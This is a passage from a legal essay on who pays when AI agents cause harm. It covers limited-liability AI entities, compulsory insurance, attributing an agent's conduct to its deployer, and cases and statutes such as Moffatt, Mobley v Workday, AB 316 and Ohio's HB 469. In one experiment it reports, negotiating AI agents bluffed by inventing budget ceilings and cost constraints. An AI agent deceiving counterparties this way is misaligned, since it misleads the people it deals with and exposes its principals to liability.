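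This is the best available answer to Blycha and colleagues' objection that sanctions cannot work on an AI agent, but it works only for agents with long-term goals. An agent whose only task is to buy olive oil by Friday loses nothing if a court empties the company's account two years later. The owner can also empty the account before the court does. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose aims differ from the AI manager's might pay out the assets as dividends and close the company.

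They would still give owners limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that an owner would lose her investment, that she could be held liable under other legal rules if she had been careless, and that making her pay for harm she could not practicably have prevented would have no deterrent effect. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that it was needed. *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument* (Brensing, 2026) also borrows from company law, proposing a two-tier structure in which AI systems operate through entities tied to a particular purpose.

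### How much capital makes care worthwhile?

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a €10 million loss. Its owner could cut the chance to 0.2% by spending €50,000 a year on closer monitoring. Assume that a court always makes the agent's company pay as much of the loss as the company can afford, and that the owner only wants to keep her average costs down.

| Most the owner can lose | Expected yearly loss without care | Expected yearly loss with care | Saving from care |
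|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €100,000 | €20,000 | €80,000 |
| €6.25 million | €62,500 | €12,500 | €50,000 |
| €1 million | €10,000 | €2,000 | €8,000 |

The monitoring is worthwhile because it costs €50,000 and prevents €80,000 of expected harm. A fully liable owner will pay for it. An owner who can lose only the €1 million she put into the company will not, because monitoring reduces her expected loss by only 0.8% of that amount, or €8,000. It becomes worthwhile for her when the company's capital reaches €6.25 million, because 0.8% of that is €50,000.

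Limited liability also affects whether the owner uses the agent at all, which Arbel and colleagues overlook when they say that liability for unpreventable harm deters nothing. Suppose monitoring can't prevent the harm and the agent earns its owner €60,000 a year. If she were fully liable, she would expect to pay €100,000 a year in damages and would switch it off. If she can lose at most €1 million, she expects to pay €10,000 a year, so she keeps it running and expects to make €50,000. On average, €90,000 of harm a year goes uncompensated.

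*Death of Liability* compares the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting many chips in the pot. People who can choose how much capital to risk will tend to risk little. Customers and lenders can counter this by refusing to deal with a company that has no money. But as Arbel and colleagues say, that does not help a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, who never chose to deal with its owner. The supplier also did not choose to deal with the wholesaler's agent.

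### Piercing the veil

Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, a remedy called piercing the corporate veil. They may do so if an owner mixed the company's money with her own or used the company to commit fraud. Some American courts also consider whether she gave the company too little capital. Arbel and colleagues rely on this remedy and want judges to use it aggressively against the owners of A-corps.

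One of the cases they cite, *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), is not encouraging. John Walkovszky was run down by a New York taxi whose owner, a company with two taxis, carried the $10,000 of insurance the law required. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, and Walkovszky alleged that they were really one business, split up to keep money away from people it injured. New York's highest court refused to let the claim against Carlton proceed as Walkovszky had pleaded it. The judges thought that if the compulsory insurance was too low, raising it was the legislature's job.

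Judges may have even less guidance when an entity is of an unfamiliar kind. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant use the example of the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that ran up large debts while trying to manage the price of tin. When it became insolvent in 1985, its creditors sued the member states. The House of Lords found no rule in English or international law that made the states pay. A statute creating AI entities could supply such a rule, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

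Even a rule that made piercing easy might not make the owner in the example liable. She put in €1 million, kept separate accounts and deceived nobody. She only decided not to spend €50,000 on monitoring. A victim could sue her directly for negligence, since limited liability doesn't protect people from claims about their own carelessness. But the victim would then have to prove what the owner should have done, and one of the main reasons for having an AI entity was to avoid having to find a careless human.

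### Zucca on splitting and shared models

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies when limited liability for AI entities is compatible with efficient care, meaning precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), his November 2026 paper identifies three ways AI entities differ from ordinary firms or make the usual capital rules unreliable.

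AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them. Suppose she runs ten agents like the one in the example, and the law requires €1 million of capital for each. If one company runs all ten, a single failure can cost her €10 million, so monitoring is worth the expense. If each agent has its own company, she still has €10 million invested, but a failure costs her only €1 million and monitoring is no longer worth the expense. Requiring her to keep two or three agents together would make little difference, because monitoring is worthwhile only when a company's capital exceeds €6.25 million, which would take at least seven agents. Zucca similarly finds that grouping only a few units into each entity leaves most of the liability shield in place.

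Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would create huge numbers of A-corps, because each would need registration and capital, and dividing a business makes it harder to run. They observe that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But Carlton's taxi business needed only ten companies, and splitting would be cheap if legislators required only a little capital for each A-corp.

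Zucca also points out that many entities may run on the same underlying model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one agent with a 1% yearly chance of causing a €10 million loss, and an insurer charges each company €100,000 a year. If the failures are unrelated, about ten agents fail in a typical year, and the insurer collects roughly what it pays out. If every failure comes from the same defect, the insurer faces no claims in 99 years out of 100 and €10 billion of claims in the other. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer collects only €100 million in the year of the claims.

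Only the developer can correct such a defect, but Zucca says it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. A lender that has passed on all the risk has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. He likens the developer to the lender and the victims to the investors, except that the victims cannot put a price on the risk they are taking.

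Lenders who securitise loans must keep at least 5% of the risk. If all 1,000 companies failed at once and each had €1 million, they could pay €1 billion of the €10 billion owed, leaving €9 billion unpaid. A developer that had to cover 5% of that shortfall, as a similar rule would require, would pay €450 million. Zucca concludes that the developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the €9 billion. If nobody could observe how much safety work it had done, it would have to bear the full €10 billion. He accepts that the 5% rule has a different purpose and uses it only to show how far existing practice is from what his model requires.

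His remaining worry is about capital rules borrowed from insurance, where companies commonly have to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. A shared failure expected once in 250 years falls outside that standard, so a company could satisfy the rule without holding any capital against it, and would gain almost nothing by making it rarer. The standard could even discourage care in the simple example. Once the owner had cut the agent's yearly risk to 0.2%, the rule would require no capital against the €10 million loss, and she would have little to lose by cancelling the monitoring.

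Zucca proposes three repairs:

- Add up liability across all the entities that one person or company controls.
- Make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models, and require them to hold enough capital to pay.
- Judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep entities solvent.

The first would restore the owner's reason to monitor her ten agents, because someone harmed by one agent could claim against the capital of all ten companies. It would need a reliable record of who controls each company. The A-corp register might partly supply this, although owners could still hide their control by putting companies in the names of friends or relatives.

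The second depends on what counts as a defect. The law professor Gerhard Wagner, cited in Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018), explains why defects are hard to define for autonomous machines. Comparing an algorithm with a human driver is a poor test, because the algorithm will prevent many human accidents but cause some that a person would have avoided. But if judges compare algorithms with one another, only the best will pass, and every other manufacturer will have to pay for all the accidents its products cause. A developer that knew it would lose most defect cases would have a strong incentive to improve its model, though perhaps also to leave the market to the leader.

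If owners are liable across all their entities and developers are liable for their models, an AI entity could still be useful as a named defendant with some money. But most of the money will come from the humans and companies behind the entity, and they could be made to pay without making the agent a legal person.

### Compulsory capital and insurance

The best reply to these criticisms is that victims often do badly under the present rules. Full liability does little to help a victim who must prove that a human was careless and cannot. In the supplier case, a negligence claim would fail however rich the wholesaler was. If the agent were required to hold €1 million of its own and to pay for its wrongful acts, the supplier could collect the full €400,000.

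Even a victim who lost €10 million might prefer to claim against the entity, which would guarantee her €1 million. If she had to prove fault to recover the full sum and had less than a 10% chance of winning, that claim would be worth less than €1 million on average, even before legal fees. This is a serious argument for guaranteed compensation, and the critics accept much of it. Chesterman recommends requiring financial security for potential harm. He would also allow corporate structures for AI systems if necessary, provided any limit on liability was transparent and subject to ordinary company rules.

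Funds for compensation can be guaranteed without legal personhood. Many countries, for example, require motorists to buy insurance without making cars legal persons.

Wagner thinks compulsory insurance would be more efficient than setting aside a fund for each robot. It could also restore the incentive to take care. An insurer covering the whole €10 million would have to charge about €100,000 a year for the unmonitored agent and €20,000 for the monitored one, so the owner would again save €80,000 by spending €50,000 on monitoring. This works only if the insurer can check that she is monitoring the agent, and if failures are independent enough that the insurer can pay the claims.

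If the policy covers only €1 million, making the robot a person still protects the manufacturer and the user from the other €9 million. Wagner accepts that there may be reasons to limit what they pay, but thinks legislators should debate such a limit openly and impose it directly, "rather than being buried in the concept of an ePerson". (The term comes from the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that some robots might become "electronic persons".)

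His objection is strongest for machines that a manufacturer sells as a closed package, because the manufacturer is then best placed to prevent accidents. In *Robot, Inc*, Wagner (2019) expects digital technology to unsettle the division of responsibility between the makers and users of products. If users assemble robots from separate hardware and software, or can alter their safety features, the victim may not know which part failed. Wagner sees a proper use for electronic persons in such cases, because the victim could claim from the robot's insurer, which would then have to work out whether the hardware maker, the programmer or the user was responsible.

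The wholesaler's agent is a product of this kind, and a single claim against its insurer would spare the supplier a dispute with three companies. But a legislator could do the same by requiring the wholesaler to insure the agent and letting the supplier claim directly from the insurer, as people injured in car accidents can in the European Union.

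## Attributing an AI agent's conduct to humans

If a legislator makes the wholesaler insure its purchasing agent, the supplier can be paid without the creation of a new legal person. Many lawyers would apply the same thinking to the rest of liability law. They think a court can treat an AI agent's actions as legally significant, for example as forming a contract or as evidence of recklessness, and still make a human or a company bear every consequence. This is the main alternative to Teubner's proposal, and if it works, nobody needs to decide whether an AI agent is an actor.

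### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), give the most detailed version. They begin with intent, because many legal rules depend on it and it is unclear whether a machine can have it. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to think he was serious. Criminal courts go further with companies, which have no minds, by imputing an employee's intent to the company or adding together what several employees knew. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent in law is a way of allocating responsibility, so a court can use the concept without deciding what goes on inside a machine.

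They divide the problem into three layers:

1. Status is about whether an entity is a legal person, with rights and standing to sue.
2. Attribution is about whether a particular legal rule should treat an event as intentional, and who is responsible for it.
3. Governance is about how to manage the risk and compensate victims, for instance through regulation or insurance.

A court can attribute an AI agent's conduct to a company while giving the agent no status at all.

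The precedents do not go quite this far. Zehmer signed the agreement himself, and a company's "knowledge" is its employees' knowledge. But when the wholesaler's AI agent tells traders that a supplier is insolvent, nobody at the wholesaler has said or believed that. The closest precedent is adding up employees' knowledge, which does not require any single employee to know everything, but some employee must still have known each piece.

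### Five factors

Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- Autonomy and initiative. The wider the gap between what a human asked for and what the system did, the stronger the case for giving its behaviour legal significance.
- Goal persistence. A system that changes its method after a setback but keeps the same objective looks purposeful.
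- Inducement of reliance. It matters whether developers designed the system to win people's trust. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot, killed himself. The judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and Gervais and Nay stress that the claim was about the design of the chatbot and did not depend on its having a mind.
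- Opacity. If a company controls a system but cannot explain what it did, a court may draw an inference against the company or demand less proof from the victim.
- Deployment context. A court should be readier to treat conduct as intentional in finance, healthcare and education, or where children use the system.

A system might meet the threshold in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial, and Gervais and Nay see this as an advantage. They do not say how much weight each factor should get.

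Two of the five factors, autonomy and persistence, are evidence that the system was pursuing something. The other three are mostly reasons it would be fair to make somebody pay, and they could all apply to a faulty blood-testing machine that pursues nothing. Opacity is probably the most useful factor in practice. A company that expects to lose a case if it cannot explain what its agent did has a good reason to keep records, whereas under Beckers and Teubner's enterprise liability the wholesaler could gain by keeping poor records.

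### Two experiments

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to find out whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent in humans.

In the first, an agent had to build a small web server that checks users' identities. The test environment presented up to four obstacles: missing software, denied file permissions, a network port already in use, and a configuration file that became corrupted partway through. The order and severity of the failures varied at random across fifty trials. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never substituted an easier objective and rarely just repeated a failed command. It finished most often when it faced all four obstacles at once. Small repairs could not work then, so it changed its whole approach, for instance by switching to another programming language.

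If a man tries the front door of a house, then the back door, then a window, a jury may infer that he is not there by accident. The agent's behaviour supports a similar inference, though fifty trials without a change of objective are compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 6%, and the agent had little incentive to do anything else. The bigger difficulty is that evidence that an agent was pursuing a goal does not show that a false statement it made in the process was deliberate. In the supplier case, the agent was persistently trying to buy olive oil, as instructed, but its false message was a mistake because it had confused two companies.

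In the second, more troubling experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence one hundred times. One had to minimise cost, keep its options open and obtain the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a script. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the agreements contained terms that appeared in neither side's instructions. The agents also bluffed, making up budget ceilings and claiming cost constraints that nobody had given them.

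Some of this bluffing is ordinary haggling, but a human salesperson who lied about costs could expose her employer to a claim for misrepresentation. Gervais and Nay use the result mainly as evidence about the humans. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, someone is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. As evidence of bluffing accumulates, a company that lets an agent negotiate unsupervised will find it harder to claim it was unaware of the risk. If it deliberately avoids testing the agent, a court may treat it as though it knew of the risk. Gervais and Nay reject the idea that a machine can be guilty and would use criminal law only as a backstop.

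### Standards without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that AI programs have no intentions and recommend two techniques that courts already use when they cannot find an intention. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Alternatively, the court can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program met an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they have replaced a human with an AI agent. For example, a firm whose software manages clients' money must be as loyal to them as a human adviser would have to be.

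Ayres and Balkin base their justification on liberty. Courts often require proof of what a speaker knew or intended because people who fear being sued or prosecuted for an honest mistake may not say things worth saying. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. The company that runs it can be frightened, however, and might withdraw a useful service. Ayres and Balkin consider the public's interest in receiving information, but do not think it justifies an easier standard for AI.

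Ayres and Balkin do not consistently apply their principle that a business owes the same care whether it uses a human or a machine. Under that principle, a newspaper that replaces a reporter with a language model should have to check facts as a reporter would. But when they discuss defamation, they say that a model is unlike a journalist and should be compared to a badly designed product. A victim would then have to show that a designer was careless, which is much harder than showing that a reporter would have made a phone call to check the facts.

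*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offers courts a way to organise the evidence, using features of an AI system as stand-ins for what the law looks for in a human. The system's goals stand in for intent, its capacity to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safeguards for care. A court would then draw a graph of how the humans, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among developers, those who adapted the model, those who deployed it and its users.

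The main example is a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not know about the copying, while the developer can point out that its product has many legitimate uses. Safeguards seem the best of the three kinds of evidence here, because humans chose them. If the developer left out a basic filter against mass copying, that is evidence of how careful the developer was. The system's ability to predict that it would infringe copyright is much weaker evidence that any human predicted it.

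Jason Allen and Florian Gamper focus more on choosing the right liability rule. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) summarises their four-part framework of artifactuality, affordance, agentivity and attribution. They reject both legal personality for AI and the view that it is a mere tool, and insist that liability must ultimately rest with a human or an existing legal person. They use a matrix to match the legal response to how transparent, well supervised and predictable a system is. The responses range from ordinary fault liability through strict liability to prohibition.

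| Proposal | Evidence | What a court or legislator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Nay | How the agent behaved, how people came to rely on it, and where a company used it | The conduct counts as intentional for a particular rule, and a human or company answers for it |
| Ayres and Balkin | What a reasonable person would have foreseen and done | The people behind the program fell below the required standard, whatever they intended |
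| Mukherjee and Chang | The system's goals, predictions and safeguards, and a graph of who influenced what | How much each human or company is to blame |
| Allen and Gamper | How transparent, supervised and predictable the system is | Whether fault liability, strict liability or a ban is appropriate |

### Contracts made by electronic agents

Attribution is least controversial in contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that almost every American state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that transacts on its own. Connecticut's version, which Ayres and Balkin quote, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The parties to the contract are the people or companies using the programs. According to Gervais and Nay, these users' decision to deploy a program for making deals supplies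 the necessary intent.

An AI agent may go further than its user wanted. Suppose the wholesaler tells traders that its agent handles all purchasing, but privately limits it to 500 crates of olive oil per order. The agent then orders 5,000 crates from a trader who does not know about the limit. If the agent were a human employee, the wholesaler would be bound through apparent authority, a doctrine that binds a principal whose own words or conduct led someone reasonably to believe that the agent had permission. Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to AI agents, since the wholesaler knows more about its agent than the trader does. The rule would not protect a trader who sold the agent a yacht, because nobody could reasonably think that a food wholesaler had authorised that.

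A court would be extending the doctrine by analogy, because the American *Restatement of Agency* does not treat a program as an agent. The court could reach the same result by treating the order as the wholesaler's own. Neither argument helps the supplier in the insolvency case, who made no contract with the wholesaler and did not rely on anything its agent said.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v Air Canada* is the best-known case of attribution outside contract law. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied incorrectly that he could apply for the discount after his trip. The airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

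Blycha and colleagues cite the case as authority on a deployer's responsibility for what an automated agent does. But the tribunal held Air Canada liable for its own carelessness. It did not have to decide whether the airline would still have been liable if it had tested and supervised the chatbot properly, which is the situation in the supplier case. The tribunal is also a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

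### Is Workday an agent?

Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over forty, sent more than a hundred applications to employers that screened candidates with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. US federal law forbids employers to discriminate and defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argues that Workday was the employers' agent.

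In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed. She thought Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. A company that merely sold a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), she was partly trying to avoid loopholes in liability.

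Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the theory against the objection that a principal is supposed to control its agent, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise the software as it works. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it, and that employers can still switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. On this account, whether a vendor is an agent depends on how much of the decision the employer has handed over, so the vendor is in effect deciding if recruiters are free to ignore the software's recommendations but almost never do.

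The alleged agent in this case is Workday, a corporation that Mobley can sue in the ordinary way, although Chang writes that "the algorithm was always the agent". The software's independence matters only as evidence of how large a part Workday played in hiring. Judge Lin's distinction between software that makes decisions and software that follows fixed rules is close to Teubner's test, but she used it to bring in a second company and gave the software no status. She also did not have to find intent in a machine, because she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those based on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent.

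The case is ongoing. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people with age-discrimination claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, but the judge disagreed. She later let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

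On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group of age claimants and refuse permission for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer chooses which features to use. The hearing on the age claims is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether Workday was an agent or whether its software discriminated against anyone.

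Blycha and colleagues report that, in a newer case against a developer, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Like the tribunal in *Moffatt*, the state is looking for fault in the company's own conduct.

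### The supplier's claim

A court following Gervais and Nay would probably have little trouble treating the insolvency message as the wholesaler's statement. The wholesaler put the agent in charge of its correspondence, the agent decided for itself what to write, and the traders believed the message because it came from a wholesaler.

The supplier is in a stronger position than Mark Walters, an American who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist realised within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. In Chang's explanation, the decision remained with the journalist because he wrote the prompt and judged the answer. Nobody at the wholesaler judged the message before it went out, and the traders who received it cancelled €400,000 of orders.

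Treating the message as the wholesaler's statement is enough if the claim does not require fault, as with defamation in England. If the claim requires negligence, the supplier must also show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, but the wholesaler supervised its agent as closely as a sensible business would.

The wholesaler could not excuse itself by saying that this error was unpredictable, because the kind of harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* similarly argues that a novel or obscure chain of causes should not excuse AI developers in personal injury cases. But foreseeability only gives the wholesaler a duty to take care, which it has fulfilled.

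Ayres and Balkin's principle, that replacing a clerk with an AI agent must not reduce the care the wholesaler owes, helps the supplier more. The court can hold the message to the standard of a careful clerk, who would have checked the court notice, and make the wholesaler compensate the supplier for its loss. If the court instead adopts their comparison with a badly designed product, the supplier has to identify a flaw that careful design would have avoided. The supplier would then recover nothing, because the developer and the software firm did their work properly.

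Some claims over false statements about a business require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Ascribing intent to the agent should not help the supplier prove this. The agent may "intend" for traders to cancel their orders, since that result is foreseeable, but it had confused two companies, and a clerk who did the same would have made an honest mistake.

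Gervais and Nay recognise that attribution will not always be enough. They think proving negligence will often be unrealistic when systems are opaque and used on a large scale, and they suggest compulsory insurance, compensation funds or enterprise liability. These belong to their third layer, governance. A victim of a careful company would therefore depend largely on new liability rules that a legislator has yet to write.

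### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks vicarious liability cannot apply to an AI system in English law, because it requires a wrongdoer and an AI system cannot legally be one. Beckers and Teubner would give the agent partial legal capacity, so that it could commit a wrong for which its principal would be liable.

Gervais and Nay address the problem only indirectly, through *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's liability for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. An AI agent's scope of work would depend on its standing instructions, so a company that gave it a broad mandate would be liable for more of its conduct. They treat the agent's autonomy as a reason for liability, because the company chose to delegate and is better placed than outsiders to know what its system can do.

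They also insist that conduct can be attributed through an AI system but never to it. In *Anderson v TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated an algorithm's recommendations of dangerous "Blackout Challenge" videos as TikTok's own expressive conduct. Gervais and Nay say that *respondeat superior* works in much the same way, by treating what an agent does as evidence of the design choices the principal made, the authority it granted and the risks it took on.

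*Respondeat superior* works differently. When a delivery driver carelessly runs a red light, his employer is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised him perfectly. The company's own conduct does not matter, so his driving is not used as evidence about it. If the insolvency message is only evidence about the wholesaler's choices, the wholesaler can answer it by showing that those choices were good. The supplier then has only an ordinary negligence claim, which it loses.

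Gervais and Nay could instead treat the message as the wholesaler's own act, however careful the wholesaler was. English judges once considered a similar theory for human employees. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman was injured at work through the carelessness of her husband, who had the same employer. Spouses could not then sue each other for such injuries, but the Court of Appeal still held the employer liable. One judge, Lord Denning, reasoned that the employer had breached its own duty. Later judges preferred the view that the employee must have committed a wrong. The case still shows that an employer can be liable for someone whom the victim cannot sue. But the husband had been careless, and it is harder to say what carelessness means for a machine.

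A court can avoid deciding whether an AI agent broke the law by treating the agent's conduct as if a human had done it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, describe AI agents as increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. The same comparison could serve as a liability rule, under which a business that uses an AI agent is liable whenever it would have been liable had an employee done the same thing. A supplier harmed by the agent could then recover its loss from the business.

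### Personhood under another name?

Gervais and Nay argue that an AI agent does not become a legal person in all but name when a court measures its conduct against a standard and somebody else answers for it. First, attribution is specific to each rule, so treating an agent's conduct as grounds for damages does not give the agent the capacity to make contracts or commit crimes, whereas personhood brings many legal consequences at once. Second, responsibility stays with a human or a company, while personhood would place it on an AI system that nobody can usefully fine or punish. Third, attribution gives the AI system no rights to own property, sue or claim constitutional protection.

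These are good reasons to prefer attributing an agent's conduct to humans over creating AI entities with their own assets. They are much weaker against Teubner's partial legal capacity, which is also limited to particular purposes, leaves the principal paying, and gives the agent no property or constitutional rights. The two approaches still differ on whether the agent itself can breach a duty, but imagining an employee in the agent's place makes even this difference hard to see in the result. Under either approach, the wholesaler pays if a careful clerk would have checked the notice, but not if the notice would have fooled her too.

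The difference matters to a judge who has no statute to apply. An English judge could adopt the imaginary employee only by abandoning the requirement of a wrongdoer, and Teubner's proposal only by giving a machine a new legal capacity. Either would be a substantial change. A legislator could enact the imaginary employee in one sentence. Teubner's proposal would also need a definition of which systems have legal capacity, and companies would have a reason to dispute whether their own systems have it.

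Whether the law treats an AI agent as a separate actor also affects the defences available to the wholesaler. Employers are generally not liable for what an employee does entirely for her own purposes. If the agent is a separate actor, the wholesaler's lawyers may argue that a particularly strange message had nothing to do with the agent's job. This argument would be harder to make if the law treated the message as the wholesaler's own, although Gervais and Nay leave some room for it by tying liability to the agent's mandate. A statute could rule out this defence under either approach, and California's AB 316 already limits a related one.

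Both approaches need a principal. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always worked through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position. In those cases, a rule that holds the principal liable does not help the victim.

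## Laws that deny AI personhood or bar blaming the machine

No legislature seems to have given an AI agent partial legal capacity. Most of those that have acted wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI systems, and have either barred that defence or declared that an AI system cannot be a person. The main exception is Argentina's government, which wants to allow companies run by AI systems with no human staff.

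### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars anyone sued over AI that they developed, modified or used from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would cover all three companies in the supplier case. Defendants may still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault.

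Legislators added the list of permitted arguments late. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that judges might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. The final text explicitly protects all three kinds of evidence.

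The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes blaming the AI as a "theoretical defense" that would probably have failed even without the bill. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with it, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's. Supporters did not want to wait for courts to reject the defense. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, complained that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

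AB 316 would change very little for the supplier. The wholesaler could no longer avoid responsibility by blaming its agent for the false message. But it could still argue that it had tested and supervised the agent properly, which is enough to defeat a negligence claim. Suing for defamation in California would probably not help, because American courts generally require at least negligence for defamation too. TechNet warned that the bill would create strict liability. The Assembly committee correctly answered that it "does not alter the basis for liability", so the supplier would still have to prove negligence and would lose.

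The line between forbidden and permitted arguments is unclear. The Assembly's judiciary committee had expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but the enacted text lets them present evidence that it did. A lawyer barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, and a judge will have to decide whether the two arguments are the same. The wholesaler would gain little from arguing unpredictability if testing had already shown how often its agent makes such mistakes.

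The ban could matter more if California also made businesses liable for AI agents' actions as they are for employees'. The Assembly committee wondered whether "owners of rogue AI" would argue, as employers sometimes do, that the agent had acted outside its job. AB 316 would probably stop a company from relying on the agent's independence alone. The statute does not itself make careful companies pay for harm their agents cause, but it would be a useful addition to a rule that did.

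### American laws against AI personhood

Other states have addressed the agent's status rather than the company's defences. According to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review, at least nine state legislatures have introduced or passed bills denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status.

| State | Progress |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law enacted in 2022 |
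| North Dakota | Law enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Law enacted in 2024; the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged it in court |
| Oklahoma | The House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Three committee hearings on a bill in October and November 2025 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee, Washington | Bills pending when Rost wrote in mid-2026 |

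In January 2027, all six states with bills will begin a new legislature or session, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Some of these texts respond more to legal rights for nature than to AI. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later a state representative, Hunter Abell, introduced a bill against granting legal status to non-human entities, which he called a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill lists AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share the same eleven prohibited categories and copy their definitions from Utah's law. Their wording is therefore poor evidence of what legislators think should happen when an AI agent harms someone.

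### Ohio's House Bill 469

Ohio's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, deals with AI alone, and in much more detail. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all legal purposes and deny them "any form of legal personhood". An AI system could not marry, own property or serve as a company's director or manager. It also could not be liable for anything, and any attempt to hold it liable would be void.

The bill would also make the owner or user who directed or employed an AI system responsible for any "direct or indirect harm" it caused, even if someone had misused it. Developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects. Read literally, the first rule favors the supplier. The wholesaler employed the agent and the lost orders are a harm, so the wholesaler would be responsible, and the supplier would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

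A judge might not read it literally. The next section of the bill provides that an owner who fails to supervise an AI system adequately may be negligent, and that provision would add little if owners always had to pay. The word "responsibility" might then only identify whom to sue, and the supplier would still have to prove a wrong in the usual way. The official summary in Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) supports the literal reading, since it describes the bill as holding users liable for harm that AI systems cause. Legislators should settle the point before they pass the bill, because the supplier's claim to €400,000 depends on it.

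The definition of "owner" is also very wide, covering anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over an AI system. A developer could therefore count as an owner and be responsible for all harm, although another clause makes developers liable only for defects. Strohacker points out that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that programmers did not anticipate, but never uses the term. Behaviour of this kind led Matthias to think nobody was responsible.

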